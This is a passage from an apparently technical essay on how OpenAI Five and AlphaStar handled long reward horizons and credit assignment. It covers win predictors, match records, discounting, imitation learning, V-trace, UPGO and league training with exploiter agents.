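OpenAI (2018) showed these estimates publicly in August 2018, when the agent played three games against strong players, four of whom had been professionals. Before the first game, the network's estimate of the agent's chance of winning was 95%, although human observers thought the teams were evenly matched. The agent won in 22 minutes. It also won the second game, with an estimate of 76.2%. For the third game, the audience deliberately chose weak heroes for the agent. The estimate started at 2.9% and rose to 17% at one point, but the agent lost after 36 minutes.

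The network could therefore predict something about a result more than half an hour away. But at the first moment, games differ almost only in the choice of heroes, so the network could have based its estimate on which combinations usually win, without any plan for winning with them.

Other predictors covered events before the end of the game. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) describes small networks that take the internal state of the agent's LSTM and predict such things as which enemy building a hero will soon help to destroy. The label is 1 just before the building falls and is multiplied by 1 − 1/900 for each timestep before that. It is 0.78 for a building that will fall in 30 seconds, 0.47 for one that will fall in 90 seconds, and close to zero for one that will fall much later or never.

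As with the predicted winner, if a 34-second segment ended before the outcome was clear, the predictor used its own estimate at that moment as the label. Suppose it gives a tower 0.8 at that point. The label for the start of the segment is then

0.8 × (1 − 1/900)²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.60

Corrections to the building predictors stopped at those small networks and did not alter the agent itself. Whatever they found in its memory was already there because it helped the agent to play or to estimate its future reward. (The predictor of the winner did have a very slight influence on the main network.)

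Raiman and colleagues tested the predictors on 1,000 self-play games, with versions of the agent from different stages of training. The more the agent had trained, the further ahead the predictors could make correct predictions from its memory. Predictions of its own team's targets reached their best by version 10,000, while predictions of the enemy's targets kept improving through version 56,000, the last one tested.

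In one example from the games against the world champions, the predictors indicated an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to take them. By then the predictors also indicated an attack on towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked after another 29 seconds. Raiman and colleagues conclude that the agent was planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In their abstract they write "minutes", which is more than these results support.

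Even 30 seconds, or 225 timesteps, is far longer than the 2.1 seconds over which training could directly teach the LSTM what to remember. Raiman and colleagues expected to find plans in the LSTM because they considered it one of the few mechanisms that could keep the agent's actions consistent over longer stretches of play. But an agent could behave consistently without storing a plan. If five heroes stand near a damaged tower and the enemy is elsewhere, attacking may be the best action at every timestep, and the agent can work that out again each time.

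The LSTM state contains information about where the heroes are and how healthy they are, so a predictor may be able to guess what comes next from the present situation, as a person watching five heroes walk toward a tower could. A predictor could also anticipate the enemy's attacks from the agent's memory, even though the agent doesn't control the enemy and can't be planning those attacks.

The predictions also changed with the circumstances. In the first game against the champions, two of the agent's heroes were attacking a tower when the enemy chased them off, and the prediction that they would help destroy it fell to zero. In the second game, the predictors indicated an attack on a tower in the enemy base until an enemy hero arrived to defend it. An agent that plans ahead should revise its plans in these situations, but an agent that only responds to what it sees would produce the same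 changes in the predictions.

Training the same predictors directly on the agent's observations would have shown whether its memory held any additional information. Altering the memory and checking whether the heroes then went to a different tower would have shown whether the agent used the information the predictors found. Raiman and colleagues report neither test. They showed that the agent's state contained useful information about the next minute or so, which a plan would require, but the agent could have had that information without planning.

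### The match record

Berner and colleagues list 24 major games that OpenAI Five played against human teams between June 2018 and April 2019. It won 19, and all five losses came in August 2018.

| Date | Opponent | Won (minutes) | Lost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | 15, 21, 32, 24 | |
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 22, 25 | 36 |
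| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 17 | 49, 39 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming; a team of Chinese stars | | 52, 46 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 49, 48, 32 | |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 24, 25, 28, 26 | |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 17, 32, 28 | |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | 38, 21 | |

Up to the end of August 2018, every game OpenAI Five lost was longer than every game it won. Berner and colleagues describe a risky early style that explains much of this. The agent preferred large group fights to gathering resources for later. If it gained an early advantage, it could win in less than 20 minutes, but if the enemy avoided those fights, it fell behind and had no way to recover. The wins were also shorter partly because the human team surrendered in five of the seven, while OpenAI Five always played on.

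The last two losses were at The International, the annual world championship. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says that the agent had a good chance of winning both games for the first 20 to 35 minutes. paiN Gaming then won one of them with what OpenAI called "high-level strategic pushes". In the other game, according to The Register (2018), the agent led nine kills to four early on, but the human team had collected gold despite having fewer towers left. Nearly two-thirds of the way through the match, the agent lost two towers while fighting Roshan, a powerful monster that drops a valuable item.

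A rule change six days before these games may also have hurt the agent. Until then, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, and the constant supply of healing items had encouraged the agent to attack without pause. The change restored the normal rules, which gave each team a single courier that could be killed. OpenAI blamed the losses on insufficient training, bugs and the remaining scripted decisions rather than on the rule change.

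By April 2019 the agent had received eight times as much training compute as the version that lost in August, and OpenAI reported that it won 99.9% of games against that version. Berner and colleagues say that it began to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as professional teams do, and that it avoided fights and gathered gold when it was behind. Two of its wins against Team Lithium lasted more than 48 minutes, so by then it could win long games against professionals.

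The agent then beat OG 2–0. In the first game, OG killed several of the agent's heroes after about five minutes, and the agent's estimate of its chance of winning fell. At about 18 minutes, the agent killed three of OG's heroes in a row and gathered its team in the middle of the map, and that estimate reached 95%. The game lasted another 20 minutes. In the second game, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, the agent dominated from the start and began destroying barracks at 17 minutes. OG lost four minutes later.

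In these games, OpenAI Five could play only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, and OG had to choose from the same 17. OG may also no longer have been the world's best team. Irpan (2019) noted that one ranking then placed it eleventh, though he didn't think this mattered much, given the agent's wins over other professionals.

Two games are too few to show whether opponents could learn to exploit the agent. The OG player N0tail said afterwards that his team would certainly win one game out of five, and would win very reliably if they could play fifty. Irpan reports that N0tail saw weaknesses in how the agent handled vision, meaning control of which parts of the map each team can see. Irpan expected somebody to find an unusual strategy that the agent couldn't handle.

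OpenAI opened the agent to the public for several days later that month. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 of them, to 29 different teams. The official win rate of 99.4% counts 3,140 abandoned games as wins. People often left when they were losing, or even after an unfavourable choice of heroes, but some probably left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, the win rate is 99.0%. Reliable exploits were therefore rare, if they existed. The result is much weaker evidence of long-range planning, because better fighting alone would beat most members of the public.

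### Fast fighting or long plans

OpenAI Five may have won its matches through fast fighting and perfect coordination, with little need to plan many minutes ahead. After its loss to paiN Gaming, The Register (2018) reported that it seemed to lack the humans' long-term strategy. Cotra later took a similar view of the agent's wins, that superb close combat made up for mediocre strategy.

The agent had several advantages in a fight. At every timestep it received about 16,000 values describing everything visible to its team, whereas a human has to move the view around the map and click to check details such as an enemy's items. Five copies of one network controlled the heroes, so each had learned to fight alongside teammates that behaved exactly as it did. If such a team wins the early fights, it gains gold and experience, which make the next fight easier. A series of small advantages can then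 look like a strategy. They may have been enough to win the second game against OG, which lasted 21 minutes.

People or separate programs made some of the decisions with the longest-lasting consequences. Scripts bought the items. A search program chose the heroes, using the network's estimated chance of winning for each of the 4.9 million possible pairings of teams. In the first game against OG, OG's first choice raised the agent's estimated chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%, and OG's next two choices raised it further. The estimate came from games in which OpenAI Five controlled both sides, so it may not hold against OG, but the agent may have started the match with an advantage that did not come from its own play.

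OpenAI argued in 2018 that the agent's behaviour was evidence of a long horizon. The agent repeatedly gave up gold to group its heroes and attack towers, and gave up its own safer lane to control the enemy's, a strategy that professionals had adopted only in the preceding few years. The shaped rewards weaken this argument, because destroying even the tower with the smallest reward gives each of the five heroes 2.25 points, or 11.25 in total, as much as the team would earn from 1,875 units of gold. The same trade could therefore be worthwhile for an agent that looked only a minute or two ahead.

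A better reply is that the agent's reactions became slower. The agent of June 2018 reacted in about 80 milliseconds. In The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018), Greg Brockman of OpenAI explained that it noticed an event 1.5 frames late on average and could act one frame after that, for a total of 2.5 frames of 33 milliseconds each, or 82.5 milliseconds. The later agent took between 5 and 8 frames, or 217 milliseconds on average, because the game kept running while the network calculated its next action. Berner and colleagues compare this with about 250 milliseconds for people in laboratory tests and suspect that players in a real game are slower. Irpan thought the agent's play against OG no longer looked superhuman, but like that of a human with excellent control of the game.

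The agent therefore became much stronger while its reactions slowed, so faster reflexes cannot explain the improvement. Its reflexes and its complete view of the available information could still have contributed to its advantage over people. The agent may also have improved mainly at judging fights. Berner and colleagues noticed that it seemed to judge precisely when a badly wounded hero could risk an attack. This skill is valuable, but its consequences usually appear within seconds.

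The horizon experiment is the best evidence against the objection. All the agents had the same observations, reaction time and scripts, and those trained with longer horizons won more often. Giving more weight to rewards beyond the original three-minute horizon, or at least to rewards within it, improved their play. Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford AI researcher whom Synced (2018) quoted that August, said OpenAI had set out to show that complex coordination and long-horizon play were possible and had succeeded. The later horizon experiment supports his claim for horizons of a few minutes.

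The experiment does not show how much the longer horizon contributed to beating OG. The agent played its own earlier version, which fought in much the same way, so a modest difference in strategy could decide many games. Against people, a difference in fighting skill might have mattered far more. Playing a match with the agent's reactions slowed further, or with a limit on how much of the map it could inspect at once, would have helped OpenAI separate the effects of strategy and fighting skill, but Berner and colleagues report no such test.

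## AlphaStar: human replays first, then reward for winning

DeepMind trained AlphaStar without discounting future rewards, so a win at the end of the game counted in full from the first action. The agent earned nothing for mining minerals or killing units. To make learning possible with such a late reward, DeepMind first trained the agent to imitate human players, then kept using their games while training it on wins and losses.

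AlphaStar made decisions less often than OpenAI Five but chose among more options each time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes games of about ten minutes and thousands of actions. Each action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking at the game again, which gives about 10²⁶ possible choices. The wait averages 370 milliseconds, so a ten-minute game contains about 1,600 decisions. Choosing on every 45-millisecond step of the game would have meant about 13,000. Letting the agent decide when to look next therefore reduced the number of decisions across which credit had to be assigned.

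### Imitating human players

Vinyals and colleagues pretrained AlphaStar by imitation on 971,000 replays of games by players with a Match Making Rating (MMR) above 3,500, the top 22%. MMR is Blizzard's skill rating and works much like a chess rating. The team trained one network for each of StarCraft II's three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg, which have their own units and buildings.

At each step of a replay, the network receives what the player could observe and assigns a probability to every option for each part of the action. Training then raises the probability of what the player actually did. The penalty for each recorded choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave it. If a player builds a barracks and the network gave that choice a probability of 20%, the penalty is 1.61. It falls to 0.69 if training raises the probability to 50%. Every part of every action provides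 this correction, so the network can learn an opening without using the result of the game.

The imitation agent's performance depended heavily on the design of its network. With a basic design, it won no games against the elite bot, a strong scripted opponent that comes with StarCraft II. Adding predicted waits between actions raised its win rate to 7%. Adding a pointer network, which picks units out of a list of varying length, raised it to 36%, and adding a transformer, which relates the units to one another, raised it to 71%. Connections that placed each unit's information at its position on the map then raised it to 87%.

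Two players in the same position may have quite different plans. One is about to build a second base and the other is preparing an early attack, and a network that sees only the position can do no better than split its prediction between them. The team therefore gave the network a summary of the plan, the statistic z. It has two parts:

- the build order, meaning the first 20 units and buildings the player constructed;
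- the cumulative statistics, which record the units, buildings, effects and upgrades present during the game.

With z as an input, the network learned to predict what a player following that plan would do next. The team set z to zero in 10% of training, so the network also learned to play without being given a plan.

They then continued training on 16,000 winning replays from players rated above 6,200. In Protoss-versus-Protoss games, this raised the win rate against the elite bot from 87% to 96%. Before any reinforcement learning, the resulting agents were rated 3,947 as Terran, 3,607 as Protoss and 3,544 as Zerg on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service. Their average rating of 3,699 was higher than the ratings of 84% of human players.

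In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, Irpan (2019) wrote that he had not expected imitation to work at all in a game this long. A small mistake puts an imitator in a position that good players seldom reach, where it has fewer examples to copy and is likely to make a larger mistake. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of decisions. A game of 1,600 decisions has eight times as many as a 200-move game of Go, so its worst-case error is 64 times as large. Yet the earlier AlphaStar that DeepMind showed in January 2019 had reached Gold level, the third of seven leagues, by imitation alone.

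Irpan guessed that a huge collection of games from players of varying skill includes many mistakes and recoveries, so the network can learn how to recover too. The final version's results fit a milder form of his original worry. The network learned to choose actions that experts often choose, but it didn't learn to play as well as they do. The players in the last stage of imitation all rated above 6,200, while the agents that copied them rated about 2,500 points lower. Under Blizzard's rating model, a player rated that much higher would almost never lose.

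### A reward for the result, with no discount

In the reinforcement learning that followed, the reward for the match was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The team applied no discount, "to accurately reflect the true goal of winning games", according to the paper's Methods section. This means γ is 1, so the earlier formula T/(1 − γ) gives no finite value and the reward horizon is the rest of the game.

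The value function therefore estimates the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A position with a 60% chance of a win and a 40% chance of a loss has a value of 0.2, whether the game will end in ten seconds or ten minutes. OpenAI Five, with its three-minute horizon, would have discounted a win ten minutes away to less than 4% of its value.

Without a discount, a quick win counts the same as a slow one. Noise from late events also counts in full, so AlphaStar relied on value estimates to limit it.

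AlphaStar also learned from fragments of games. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which presents a small version of the system built from DeepMind's published description, lists AlphaStar's training sequences as 64 steps long. At the average wait between steps, that is about 24 seconds of play. A ten-minute game makes about 25 such sequences, and in all but the last, AlphaStar had to bootstrap from a value estimate, as OpenAI Five did.

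### Carrying the result back

AlphaStar's learning algorithm used TD(λ) to train the value function, and V-trace and UPGO to train the policy, the part of the network that chooses actions.

TD(λ) sets a target for each value estimate by blending the next estimate with what happened later. Without a discount, the target is

Gₜ = rₜ + (1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λGₜ₊₁

where V(sₜ₊₁) is the estimate for the next state. As in OpenAI Five's advantage estimation, a smaller λ puts more trust in the value function.

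V-trace deals with experience that is slightly out of date. AlphaStar's learner trained on games played by earlier versions of the agent, and it used each piece of data twice. If the current agent is less likely to take an action than the version that played it, V-trace reduces the weight of that action to

ρ = min(current probability ÷ earlier probability, 1)

For example, an action whose probability has dropped from 10% to 5% counts half as much. These weights multiply over a sequence, so if each is 0.8, the evidence from ten steps later has a weight of only 0.11. StarCraft II makes this worse because many different actions do nearly the same thing. If the agent now sends its army to a point slightly to the left, its earlier action may get a low weight even though its behaviour has hardly changed.

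Vinyals and colleagues reduced the problem by correcting separately for the type of action, the wait and the remaining details, so changing a move's destination no longer reduced the weight given to the decision to move. They left the value function's TD(λ) targets uncorrected, which made them less accurate on average but less noisy.

UPGO, short for "upgoing policy update", addresses bad play later in the sequence. When judging an action, it follows the game forward for as long as the agent's subsequent actions turn out at least as well as expected. At the first worse-than-expected action, it stops and uses the value estimate from just before that action. In symbols,

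Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ if Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ≥ V(sₜ₊₁), and otherwise rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁)

Q is the estimated value of taking a particular action. The team approximated it as the next reward plus the value of the state that followed. UPGO then makes the action more likely if G is greater than V(sₜ), and less likely if G is smaller.

Suppose an agent sends out its army, attacks, starts winning, chases the enemy into a trap and loses the game. The table shows how each method would treat this game, with λ set to 0.8 for illustration and no correction for old data.

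| Action | Value before the action | TD(λ) target for that value | UPGO return | UPGO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the army out | 0 | −0.45 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Attack | 0.1 | −0.59 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| Chase the enemy | 0.4 | −0.84 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Fight on in the trap | −0.2 | −1 | −1 | −0.8 |

Learning from the final result alone would make all four actions less likely. UPGO makes the first two more likely and the chase less likely, so a later blunder does not count against a sound attack. But UPGO can give too much credit. If the enemy's hidden army would have ruined any attack, the fall from 0.4 to −0.2 was a predictable consequence of attacking, and UPGO would still credit the attack. The team used UPGO alongside V-trace, which does account for the bad outcome, and the value function's targets also fell after the loss.

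Vinyals and colleagues compared these methods by training agents against a fixed set of opponents. V-trace alone gave an average win rate of 49%. Training the value function with TD(λ) raised it to 73%, and adding UPGO raised it to 82%.

Giving the value function the opponent's observations during training, as well as the agent's own, had an even larger effect. Without the opponent's observations, the win rate was 22% instead of 82%.

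Giving the value function both players' observations could help so much because each player sees only part of the game. Suppose an attack succeeds when the enemy's army is away and fails when it is at home, and the agent cannot see where the army is. A value function with the same limited information might estimate 0 in both cases. That estimate would be wrong either way, and training would reward the attack in one case and punish it in the other for something the agent could not know. With both players' observations, the value function can predict a win in the first case and a loss in the second, so its errors are smaller and better reflect how well the agent attacked. The policy never receives the extra information, and the agent does not need the value function when it plays people.

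### Human games during reinforcement learning

Better credit assignment helps only with strategies the agent tries. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so training will discourage building them before the agent learns what they are good for.

Imitation can greatly increase an agent's chance of completing a long strategy. Suppose an air strategy depends on ten decisions. An agent that gets each one right 5% of the time will complete the strategy about once in 10¹³ games. An agent that imitation has raised to 80% will complete it about once in nine. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an article published alongside the paper, says that without prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies.

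Reinforcement learning started from the imitation agent but could make it forget strategies whose benefits came late, so the team used human data in two more ways.

One was a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy. At each step, it measured how far the current agent's action probabilities were from the imitation agent's, again using KL divergence. If human players build aircraft in a certain position one time in ten and the agent has almost stopped doing so, the penalty pushes the probability back up. The agent can still depart from human play if the reward for winning outweighs the penalty.

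The other was the pseudo-reward the main agents received for following a strategy z sampled from a human game. For the build order, the team measured the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into another. Here is a shortened example for a Protoss player.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human game | pylon | gateway | gas extractor | second base | cybernetics core |
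| Agent | pylon | pylon | gateway | gas extractor | second base |

If we compare the lists position by position, only the first building matches. But deleting the extra pylon and adding a cybernetics core at the end makes the lists identical, so the edit distance is 2. An agent that built five pylons would have an edit distance of 4. The first agent's distance is lower because it followed most of the plan, though slightly late.

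For the cumulative statistics, the team used the Hamming distance, which counts the places where two lists of equal length differ. Suppose the human game included ground soldiers, aircraft and cloaked units but no siege weapons. If the agent's game included only ground soldiers and cloaked units, the distance is 1, because the lists differ only on aircraft. This part of the pseudo-reward could encourage the agent to carry out a plan beyond the opening.

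Each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25% and had its own value function, which kept predictions about following a build order separate from predictions about winning. Like OpenAI Five's shaped rewards, the pseudo-rewards do not cancel out over a game, so an agent could earn them for copying a poor plan. But they applied only part of the time, and the team also trained agents without a given z, so those agents could choose their own strategy. AlphaStar also played without a given z in its games against people.

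Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar dealt with the delay without shortening its reward horizon by discounting. Human data narrowed the search to strategies that had some chance of working, pseudo-rewards gave the agent feedback on whether it was following a plan, and the value function carried the final result back through the game. None of this feedback assigned a reward to a unit of gold or a tower, but choosing what to include in z still required knowledge of StarCraft II. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs a large supply of human demonstrations.

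### Training without the human data

The team tested each use of human data in a smaller setting, with one map, only Protoss players and 10¹⁰ steps of reinforcement learning. They rated the agents on an Elo scale, anchored at 0 for a bot that never acts. On this scale, StarCraft II's very easy bot rates 418 and its elite bot 603.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
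| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation agent | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with the statistic z as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent ended up well below the very easy bot. Imitation alone did far better than reinforcement learning alone. When the team used human data only for the starting point, reinforcement learning added just 84 points over imitation. Keeping the agent close to human play added another 380, and z added 140. Most of the improvement over imitation therefore depended on using human data throughout training.

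The experiment used a single training budget, about a twentieth of the steps that the system could process for each agent in the 44-day final run, so it does not show that an agent could never learn StarCraft II from random weights. David Silver, who co-led the project, said in January 2019 that an early version had beaten the game's built-in bots with basic strategies after self-play alone. *AI and Wargaming* (2020), a review of game-playing systems, says that reinforcement learning by itself reached a high level and that only Grandmaster level required human demonstrations. Silver's account supports a weaker claim, that an agent could learn the basics through self-play, and the rating of 149 shows that even this did not happen reliably.

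### Exploration or credit assignment

An agent trained without human data might fail because it never tries a good strategy (an exploration problem) or because it tries good strategies but cannot work out which actions led to reward (a credit assignment problem). The experiments with human data do not cleanly separate these two causes.

Difficulty with exploration probably explains most of the failure from random weights. To win, an agent has to gather resources, construct the right buildings, produce an army and find every enemy building. Two agents that act at random will rarely do all this, so most of their games would end in a draw or no result, and even a perfect method of credit assignment would have few wins to learn from. Dota 2 is easier for a beginner because its creeps attack regardless of what the heroes do, and OpenAI's agent with no shaped rewards learned to beat a scripted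 bot. A late reward alone therefore did not prevent learning in that game, though the comparison is rough because the agents and their training budgets differ.

The small gain from the imitation starting point also suggests that exploration mattered, since that agent could already play a variety of reasonable games. DeepMind's explanation is that ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on the strategies that are easiest to improve and abandons the rest, while the penalty and z kept the others in use.

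But both gave the agent feedback well before the result. The penalty applied to every action, so it could keep the agent near sensible play when noise in the final result pushed it in a random direction. The pseudo-reward depended on whether the agent was following a plan. Some of their combined 520-point gain may therefore have come from easier credit assignment.

The experiments on the learning algorithm provide more direct evidence that credit assignment was also a serious difficulty. Giving the value function the opponent's observations raised the win rate from 22% to 82%. This made the learning signal less noisy, but did not show the agent any new strategies or let it see more while playing. The gains from TD(λ) and UPGO are further evidence. The difficulty presumably remained even for agents that had learned from human games, since the tests removed components other than the human data.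 How much of it came from the length of the game is unknown, because hidden information creates noise in short games as well.

The team could have separated the problems by training an agent from random weights with shaped rewards, or by keeping the human data and varying the length of the game. They report neither experiment. The rating of 149 is good evidence that AlphaStar needed human data at that budget, but it doesn't show how much a ten-minute horizon lowers performance.

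### Results against human players

DeepMind tested the full AlphaStar system on Battle.net, using anonymous accounts to play against people who had agreed to take part. The games used the ordinary rules and four maps from the normal selection. The final agents each played 30 games after 44 days of training in a league, a population in which some agents specialise in finding others' weaknesses.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Games won | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
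|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

All three reached Grandmaster, the highest league, and their average rating was above that of 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The training depended on human data, but reinforcement learning raised the average rating by more than 2,300 points from the imitation agents' 3,699.

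### Speed, camera and precision

In January 2019, critics objected that AlphaStar won its first matches against professionals through superhuman speed and precision. That version could also act on the whole map without moving a camera. For the Battle.net games, DeepMind limited the agent to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it use a camera that gave full information only about the area in view. Processing and network delays added about 110 milliseconds between an observation and the resulting action.

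AlphaStar's average number of effective actions per minute was slightly higher than its human opponents', but its peaks were much lower. More speed would not necessarily have helped, since in the smaller training setting, removing the action limit lowered the rating from 1,540 to 1,392, while halving the limit lowered it only to 1,536. Vinyals and colleagues suspect that an agent with unlimited speed spends its training refining how it fights and learns fewer strategies. Using the camera reduced the imitation agent's win rate against the elite bot from 96% to 87%.

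Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player and co-author of the paper, found the new conditions fair and said that the agent's control was precise but did not feel superhuman. Liu and colleagues still consider the conditions unfair to people, citing action rates, camera movement and accuracy. The action limit prevented AlphaStar from winning by speed alone, but the agent could still select units anywhere on the map and target locations outside the camera view more accurately than a person can. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that some players who watched its replays saw actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a human.

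### Unfamiliar strategies

Other critics accepted that AlphaStar fought well but doubted its strategy. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told *Scientific American* that the agent was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before and was not close to world-champion level. Irpan described a rough consensus that AlphaStar had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game but won through very good mechanics.

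*AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, a post by someone who had followed the games that summer, makes the most detailed case. It argues that AlphaStar had a few solid plans for each race but rarely adjusted them to what the opponent was doing. The Zerg agents relied on early attacks that were easy to stop if expected. The author reasons that because no agent in the league played a strong late-game Zerg, the Protoss and Terran agents never learned to face one and were weaker against human Zerg players.

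The match results give little support to that last claim. The Protoss and Terran agents together won 20 of 27 games against Zerg players and 23 of 33 against the others, which shows no weakness against Zerg. However, there are too few games to rule out a difference, and the opponents varied in strength. AlphaStar's own Zerg agent had the lowest rating of the three.

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar against unfamiliar strategies by training 17 Protoss agents outside the league to follow particular plans, such as an early attack with defensive cannons. The main agents did better against these agents as training went on, which is evidence that AlphaStar could generalise beyond the opponents it trained against. But human players already used these plans, and the 17 agents did not look for new weaknesses. The Battle.net games were not a strong test either, because opponents did not know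 whom they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not measure how well AlphaStar would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it.

Scientific American reports that DeepMind considered its benchmark met, even though the agent had not beaten the world's best player. Soon afterwards, AlphaStar won four of five exhibition games against Serral, the 2018 world champion, who was not playing on his own equipment. The post's author then withdrew a suggestion that DeepMind had given up on matching the best players, but stood by the criticism of AlphaStar's strategy. In the game it lost, AlphaStar kept producing units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack long after Serral had moved on to stronger units.

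A win in the fortieth minute counted as much for the Zerg agents as a win in the fifth, so a short reward horizon cannot explain their preference for early attacks. A more likely reason is that early attacks were easier to learn. They take fewer correct decisions to complete, and unprepared human players lose to them. To learn late-game play, an agent has to reach the late game against opponents good enough to make those skills useful, and the league may have produced too few such games.

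The post's complaint about building placement, on the other hand, looks like a problem of credit assignment. In one game, the mid-training version of AlphaStar trapped its own new units behind its factories, destroyed a building to free them, and began rebuilding it before they could get out. According to the post, the position of a single building seldom matters much, but the layout of a whole base can decide a later battle. Even without discounting, a learner would need a great many games to detect such small contributions to a win or a loss. Human replays could show AlphaStar where players usually put a building, but not why they put it there.

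## How much play and compute the two agents used

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar generated most of their experience by playing against other agents, so what they learned depended on whom they played. An agent that plays its own latest version always has an opponent of about its own strength, but it practises only against the way that version plays. DeepMind uses rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the danger. An agent that prefers rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, returning to its original strategy even though each version beats the one before it.

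### How OpenAI Five chose its opponents

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against earlier ones. Berner and colleagues included the earlier versions to avoid "strategy collapse", in which an agent needs only a few strategies to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to deal with other strategies.

The system saved a copy of the agent every ten iterations, where an iteration is 32 updates of the network. Each saved version i had a quality score qᵢ, and the system picked it as an opponent with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. A new copy started with the highest score in the pool. Whenever the current agent beat version i, the system lowered that version's score:

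qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N × pᵢ)

where N is the number of saved versions. If version i won, its score stayed the same. Dividing by pᵢ compensates for the fact that some versions play more often than others, so on average a score falls in proportion to how often the agent beats that version. Opponents that always lose gradually drop out, and those that still cause trouble remain. While the agent was improving quickly, the system picked mostly recent versions. As progress slowed, it drew opponents from a much longer stretch of training.

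The researchers also varied the games. Heroes started with slightly different amounts of gold, experience and speed, and each side received a random selection of heroes. The health of Roshan, a monster that drops a valuable item, ranged from zero to full. New agents had no chance against a healthy Roshan and would have learned never to approach it. Sometimes meeting a weak one let them discover that killing it was worthwhile.

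### AlphaStar's league

Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents at once in AlphaStar's league, which also contained frozen copies of those agents from earlier in training. The paper calls these copies players, and training had produced almost 900 of them by the end.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3, one for each race | 3, one for each race | 6, two for each race |
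| Purpose | Beat everyone | Find weaknesses in the current main agents | Find weaknesses shared by the whole league |
| Opponents | 35% latest main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Latest main agents, or sometimes earlier versions if those are too strong | All past players |
| When the league saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After the exploiter beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After the exploiter beats every past player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
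| Return to the imitation agent | Never | After every copy | After a copy, with a probability of 25% |

An exploiter does not have to be a good all-round player. A main exploiter might find one early attack that the main agents cannot stop, even if a competent human easily could. The main agents then face that attack repeatedly until they learn to defeat it, and the exploiter restarts from the imitation agent to look for another weakness. DeepMind compares exploiters to practice partners who try to expose a friend's flaws rather than beat every possible opponent.

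The league also had to decide which past players an agent should face. An older method, fictitious self-play, chooses among them all with equal probability. This prevents cycles but wastes many games on opponents that the agent almost always beats. DeepMind found that it did not produce strong agents. Vinyals and colleagues instead chose each opponent with a probability proportional to f(x), where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent. The usual choice was

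f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ

which favours the hardest opponents, more strongly for larger p. Main exploiters, and main agents that were struggling, used f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of similar strength. The table shows how often an agent would meet each of three past players under these rules, with p set to 1 for illustration.

| Agent's chance of winning | Equal choice | Hardest first | Similar strength |
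|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 33% | 2% | 5% |
| 70% | 33% | 27% | 54% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 41% |

If the league chose all opponents equally often, an agent could keep losing to a rare strategy, because losing to one player in a hundred hardly changes its average win rate. When the league chooses hard opponents more often, the agent plays that one player in a large share of its games until it learns to win.

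A league of main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540 in the smaller setting that Vinyals and colleagues used to test AlphaStar's use of human data. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. If the limit of 10¹⁰ steps applied to each agent separately, the larger leagues also used more play in total, which could explain part of the gain.

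Playing against past versions raised the agents' overall rating only a little, but it did a lot to stop them from forgetting how to beat those versions. Agents that played only the latest versions reached a rating of 1,519, 21 points below agents that also played past ones. They won an average of 46% of games against their own most difficult past version, compared with 71% for the other group.

Vinyals and colleagues searched the full league for rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in at least 70% of games. They found about three million that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents usually beat older ones, so they were improving and not just cycling through strategies.

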